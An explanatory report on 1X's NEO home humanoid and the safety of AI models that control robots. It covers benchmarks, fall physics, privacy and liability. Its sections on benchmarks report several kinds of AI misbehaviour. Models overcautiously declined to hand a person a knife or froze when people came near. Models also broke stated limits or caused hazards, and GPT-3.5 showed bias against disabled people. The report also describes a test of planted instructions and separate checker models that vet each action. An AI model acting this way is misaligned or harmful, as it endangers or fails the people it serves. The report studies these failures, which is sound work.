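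In January, 1X had written that developers who build robot models on vision-language models often have to add training goals to make up for shortcomings in spatial reasoning. It gave Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as an example. But 1X's own video model also had trouble with spatial reasoning and misjudged depth.

Google also has an advantage in data because it owns YouTube, and Børnich now argues that general internet video is the foundation of robot intelligence. If he is right, 1X's edge would have to come from the robot data it adds, which depends on getting NEO into homes quickly.

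The choice may also be less absolute than "own the entire stack" suggests. A large outside model could understand the request and plan the steps while a smaller 1X model controlled the body, much as an unnamed language model already sets goals for Redwood. All-In named Google DeepMind as a possible partner for such reasoning in Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid. If 1X opens NEO to other developers, they could compare OpenAI's or Google's models with 1X's own on the same robot and chores, which would be much fairer than any comparison available so far.

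## What large AI models in home robots mean for safety

Børnich thinks safe contact with people depends mainly on how the robot's body is built. In *Tendons, Not Gears*, jfrick quotes him as saying, "This is not an AI problem. This is a hardware problem." He said this was why 1X started with the motors, and he took as his model people and animals, which move with very little energy.

Børnich told NVIDIA's podcast in 2025 that robots need to be careful around a pet or hold the door for an elderly person, and that to learn this "they have to live and learn among us". That kind of care has to come from the AI model or a person controlling the robot, not from the motors.

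NEO weighs about 30 kg, roughly half as much as many humanoids of adult height. Its soft covering spreads the force of a bump, and its tendon drive avoids the high-ratio gears that make a robot's arm hard to push away. These protections work whichever AI model runs the robot. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) notes that NEO's hands also have touch sensing and force control. Force control is software, but it can limit a grip without identifying the object in the hand.

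Børnich has also said that NEO can't pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The motors can enforce the weight limit, but the other limits depend on the AI model or the human operator recognising that a pan is hot or that the object under a tea towel is a knife.

### Bumps and falls

A robot that walks into someone can transfer up to its full kinetic energy, which is half its mass times its speed squared. At 1.4 metres per second, a normal human walking pace, a 30 kg robot carries about 29 joules and a 60 kg robot about 59. The injury also depends on where the robot hits the person and how hard its surface is, which is why the soft covering matters.

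If its centre of mass is 0.85 metres above the floor, a 30 kg robot releases up to 250 joules when it topples, more than eight times its kinetic energy while walking. A 60 kg robot of the same height would release about 500 joules. Only part of this energy would go into a person in the way, but even a light humanoid could injure a toddler by falling on them.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, makes falling central to his case against humanoids in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Today's humanoids keep their balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into a stiff body. If a robot loses its balance, its legs can swing freely at speed and hit anything nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. He expects no humanoid to be certified for use around people until someone invents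 a much safer way for them to walk.

Brooks also warned against assuming that larger humanoids are safe because small ones seem to be. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by eight, so moving it in the same way takes eight times the energy. A fall releases about sixteen times the energy, because the centre of mass also starts twice as high.

NEO's low weight is a good answer to the second argument. 1X built a robot of about adult height with much less mass than a small robot would have if scaled up to that height, and the tendon drive makes its limbs less stiff than those Brooks describes. But halving the weight only halves the energy of a fall, and Brooks' underlying objection applies to any robot that has to balance. In a reply to a reader, he pointed out that a walking robot can fall on someone just because it loses power. Cutting the power, the usual way to make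 a dangerous machine safe, could therefore cause an accident.

Safety standards have yet to catch up with home robots that run on large AI models. The standards that *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) draws on were written for industry. ISO 10218-1 covers the physical hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066 gives guidance on limiting power and force when people work beside them. A commenter on Brooks' essay, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that work to extend the industrial standards to humanoids was under way. In the meantime, companies could separate the robots from their workers, but a family can't do the same with a robot that does its housework. Even for factories, the commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure.

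Other investors and founders in the industry were more cautious, and had told Sifted that robots safe enough for a place as messy as a home were still years away. Alina Kolpakova of Humanoid, a London company that makes robots for industry, said investors expected household adoption in 10 or 20 years. Humanoid had chosen a different market, so it had an interest in that view.

### A cloth on a hot stove

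If someone asks NEO to tidy the kitchen, it could start a fire by laying a tea towel on a hob that is still hot. Moving slowly, using almost no force and touching nobody wouldn't prevent this. Neither would the rule against picking up hot, sharp or heavy objects, because a tea towel is none of these.

The robot's low-energy body provides physical safety by limiting the harm it can do through contact. But preventing a fire also requires semantic safety, the ability to recognise and refuse an action that is dangerous in context. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes semantic safety as covering the countless common-sense constraints of places where people live. Nobody can list all these constraints in advance, so a large model's general knowledge is attractive.

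Google DeepMind uses both kinds. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. Børnich starts with the robot's body and Google DeepMind with the model, which is unsurprising given what each company makes. But a light body doesn't solve the problem with the towel.

### How well do models recognise danger?

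Google DeepMind tests semantic safety with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, which included questions based on hospital reports of real injuries. Two leading models of the time scored about 90% on these questions.

Jindal and colleagues made a harder version of the test, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a limit on what the robot can do. People supplied the correct answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The top score fell to 74% when models had to judge whether an action would make things better or worse. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did much worse on video than on text.

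The image test came closest to controlling a robot. A model might be told that its arm can lift 10 kg, then have to point to the objects it could safely pick up. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse across the benchmark. A model that runs on a home robot has to be small and fast, so much of NEO's common sense would have to come from the language model outside the robot, not from Redwood.

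These models were from September 2025, and newer ones do much better on related tests. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces figures Google published in July 2026 for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks. The model followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time, up from 47.2% for the version released in April. It scored 93% on a test of noticing people within a metre, up from 51.1%. The April version had done worse on both tests than two general-purpose models, so specialising a model for robots doesn't automatically make it safer.

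Alongside that model, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest benchmark in the series. It tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google left the scores to a separate technical report. A robot also has to react in time, for example by recognising the hot hob before it lets go of the towel. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), existing benchmarks test this in simulation or on video, but don't time the whole response on a real robot.

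Treating people safely involves more than refusing dangerous requests. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested language models on decisions a robot might face, varying the description of the person involved. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people as partners in a shared task. It also preferred to ask a non-disabled person to cook dinner, even when the other person's disability had no bearing on cooking. These results are a concern because the industry often presents its robots as help for elderly and disabled people.

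Azeem and colleagues also asked models to rate harmful instructions, such as taking away someone's mobility aid. A model failed if it rated even one as acceptable or feasible, or if it called an impossible task feasible. Every model failed. The researchers defend this strict rule by comparing it to aircraft testing, where one critical failure is enough to ground a design. But failing the test doesn't show how often a model would go wrong, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

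### Current models on real robot arms

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides much more recent evidence, from models that had to act as well as answer questions. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot arm. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others become dangerous during the task, such as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket where the robot is about to drop a dumbbell. The benchmark also tests whether a robot obeys instructions planted on a note, and whether it remembers that a pan has been on the heat.

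The researchers then added three checks by a separate, faster model. It reviews the task before planning starts, reviews each action before the robot makes it, and checks again just before the gripper opens or pours. In the stove example, the last check would come when the towel is already above the hob.

| Model | Harmful runs in simulation | With checks | Harmful runs on a real arm | With checks |
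|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The harmful runs include near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Luna from tests on the real arm because it had moved the arm unpredictably in early trials.

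The checks added less than 2% to the time per task for the two models that were timed and cost about half a US cent per run, so leaving them out is hard to defend. The lack of incidents on the real arm is encouraging but weak evidence, since a model that causes harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without an incident. The researchers also chose the tasks for their hazards, so the rates don't predict how often a robot would cause harm during ordinary housework.

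With people nearby, the models had the opposite problem. None of the four best performers on the real arm managed to hand a small knife to a person or move a cleaver safely around someone's hand, and they often declined or never started. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents Google's model stopping a humanoid when someone comes near and resuming once the area is clear as progress. That makes sense in a warehouse, but a home robot that froze whenever anyone came close would be safe but little help to someone who needs support getting out of a chair.

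None of these studies tested NEO. The ASIMOV and Azeem studies tested models on their own, while Zhu and colleagues used robot arms fixed in place. Their results would apply more directly if 1X lets outside developers put models from OpenAI or Anthropic on NEO, as it plans to, because developers would install models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### A robot that changes after the test

A home robot's AI model can change after a safety test, whereas a manufacturer can weigh the robot or drop it on a test dummy and expect the same result a year later. 1X wants NEO to learn new tasks from its own successes and failures, so a robot that a tester approved in January may behave differently by June. Within four months, Google's planning model went from following fewer than half of its safety instructions to following nearly all of them. That was an improvement, but it shows that test results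 for one version are a poor guide to how the next will behave.

If robots learn to be careful by living with people, as Børnich argues, they have to live with people before they have learned it. The robot's light body makes this more acceptable because early mistakes involving physical contact should do little harm, but it doesn't make mistakes with stoves, medicines or cleaning products less dangerous.

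1X could approve tasks one at a time, starting with laundry and adding the kitchen only after NEO had passed tests there. Azeem and colleagues similarly suggest validating a robot for particular settings if its makers can't show that it is safe in general. Such limits would conflict with 1X's promise that NEO can turn "any prompt" into action, and they might slow the learning that Børnich is counting on.

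Another option is to keep the safety checks separate from the main model and leave them unchanged while that model learns. The RoboRisk results only partly support this approach. With the same checks in place, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in simulation, while GPT-6 Luna caused harm in 12.7% of runs, because weaker models proposed more unsafe actions and the checks didn't stop all of them. Changing the main model can therefore change the risk even when the checks stay the same, so 1X would still have to retest the whole robot after a major update.

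The policy paper *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) criticises current standards for focusing too narrowly on hardware and calls for them to cover psychological and social harm as well. Another, *ARC* (2026), argues that ASIMOV-Agentic can test a model but can't certify a complete robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. For NEO, each home would be a different site, with its own stairs, pets and medicine cabinet.

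Børnich may expect the models to change faster still. StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, an automated summary of his July 2026 interview, lists a "hard takeoff timeline" among his topics. The phrase usually means AI improving so quickly that people have little time to react. It doesn't show how dangerous he thinks such a change would be. If AI does improve that quickly, testing each new version thoroughly will become harder.

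### The person behind the camera

1X is relying on people until the models are good enough. Børnich acknowledged that remote operators would do most of NEO's work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and can recognise a hot hob without special training. A commentary in The Robot Report urged 1X to make remote operation the product, with workers cleaning homes and hotels through the robots.

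The drawback of having a person operate the robot remotely is that a stranger can see inside the home through its camera. Under 1X's stated rules, owners use an app to choose when an operator may take control and for which tasks, and the operator needs their approval. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners can also have people blurred in the video and mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as off limits. Børnich acknowledged that a security breach was always possible.

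These rules also limit what the operator can do for safety. An operator who can connect only on Tuesday afternoons, for example, can't prevent an accident on Wednesday. Blurring protects a child's privacy, but if it hides the whole figure, the operator may not realize that the person reaching for the bottle is a child. 1X can't test the rules in an ordinary buyer's home until customers receive their robots.

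Owners have a reason to relax NEO's privacy settings, since Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data they share. 1X also uses the recordings for training. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports an informal poll about robots learning from data recorded at home. Of 870 respondents, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, while 48 were happy to let NEO train in their home. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure but still liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. The respondents weren't a representative sample, but the poll suggests that many potential buyers would want strict settings, which would leave 1X with less data.

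Visitors haven't agreed to anything in the owner's app. Google's terms for its robot models are stricter. According to Utomo, they require users to notify identifiable people and get their consent before the robot is around them.

### Who is responsible?

Based on what is known, it would be a mistake to blame OpenAI if NEO set fire to a kitchen, though the "OpenAI-backed" label could lead people to do so. The fund that carries OpenAI's name bought a small stake, and shareholders don't normally answer for a company's products. Lightcap's description of 1X's technology as safe, made when the fund invested, was an investor's praise rather than a safety assessment.

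OpenAI's position would be different if it supplied a model that chose the robot's actions, though a supplier may still try to pass responsibility to its customers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for Google's planning model, bars customers from using the model for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that could rule out much housework. Utomo also quotes Google's instructions to developers: "it is your responsibility to maintain a safe environment around the robot."

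Azeem and colleagues, citing earlier research on fairness, describe a similar habit in AI development more broadly. Model developers and application builders each tend to leave the problem to the other. In a home, the injured person may be a guest who has no contract with either.

1X designs the motors, makes the hands, trains the models and employs the operators for its robots. If a robot causes harm, 1X is the obvious company to hold responsible because few other companies are involved.

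Opening NEO to other companies' models would make it even harder to decide who is responsible for an accident. Suppose an owner installs a model from OpenAI and the robot puts a towel on the hob. 1X could say it didn't choose the action, OpenAI could say it didn't build the robot, and both could blame the owner for combining them. 1X could reduce the problem by keeping its own checks on every action, whichever model is installed. It would then share responsibility for the actions those checks allowed.
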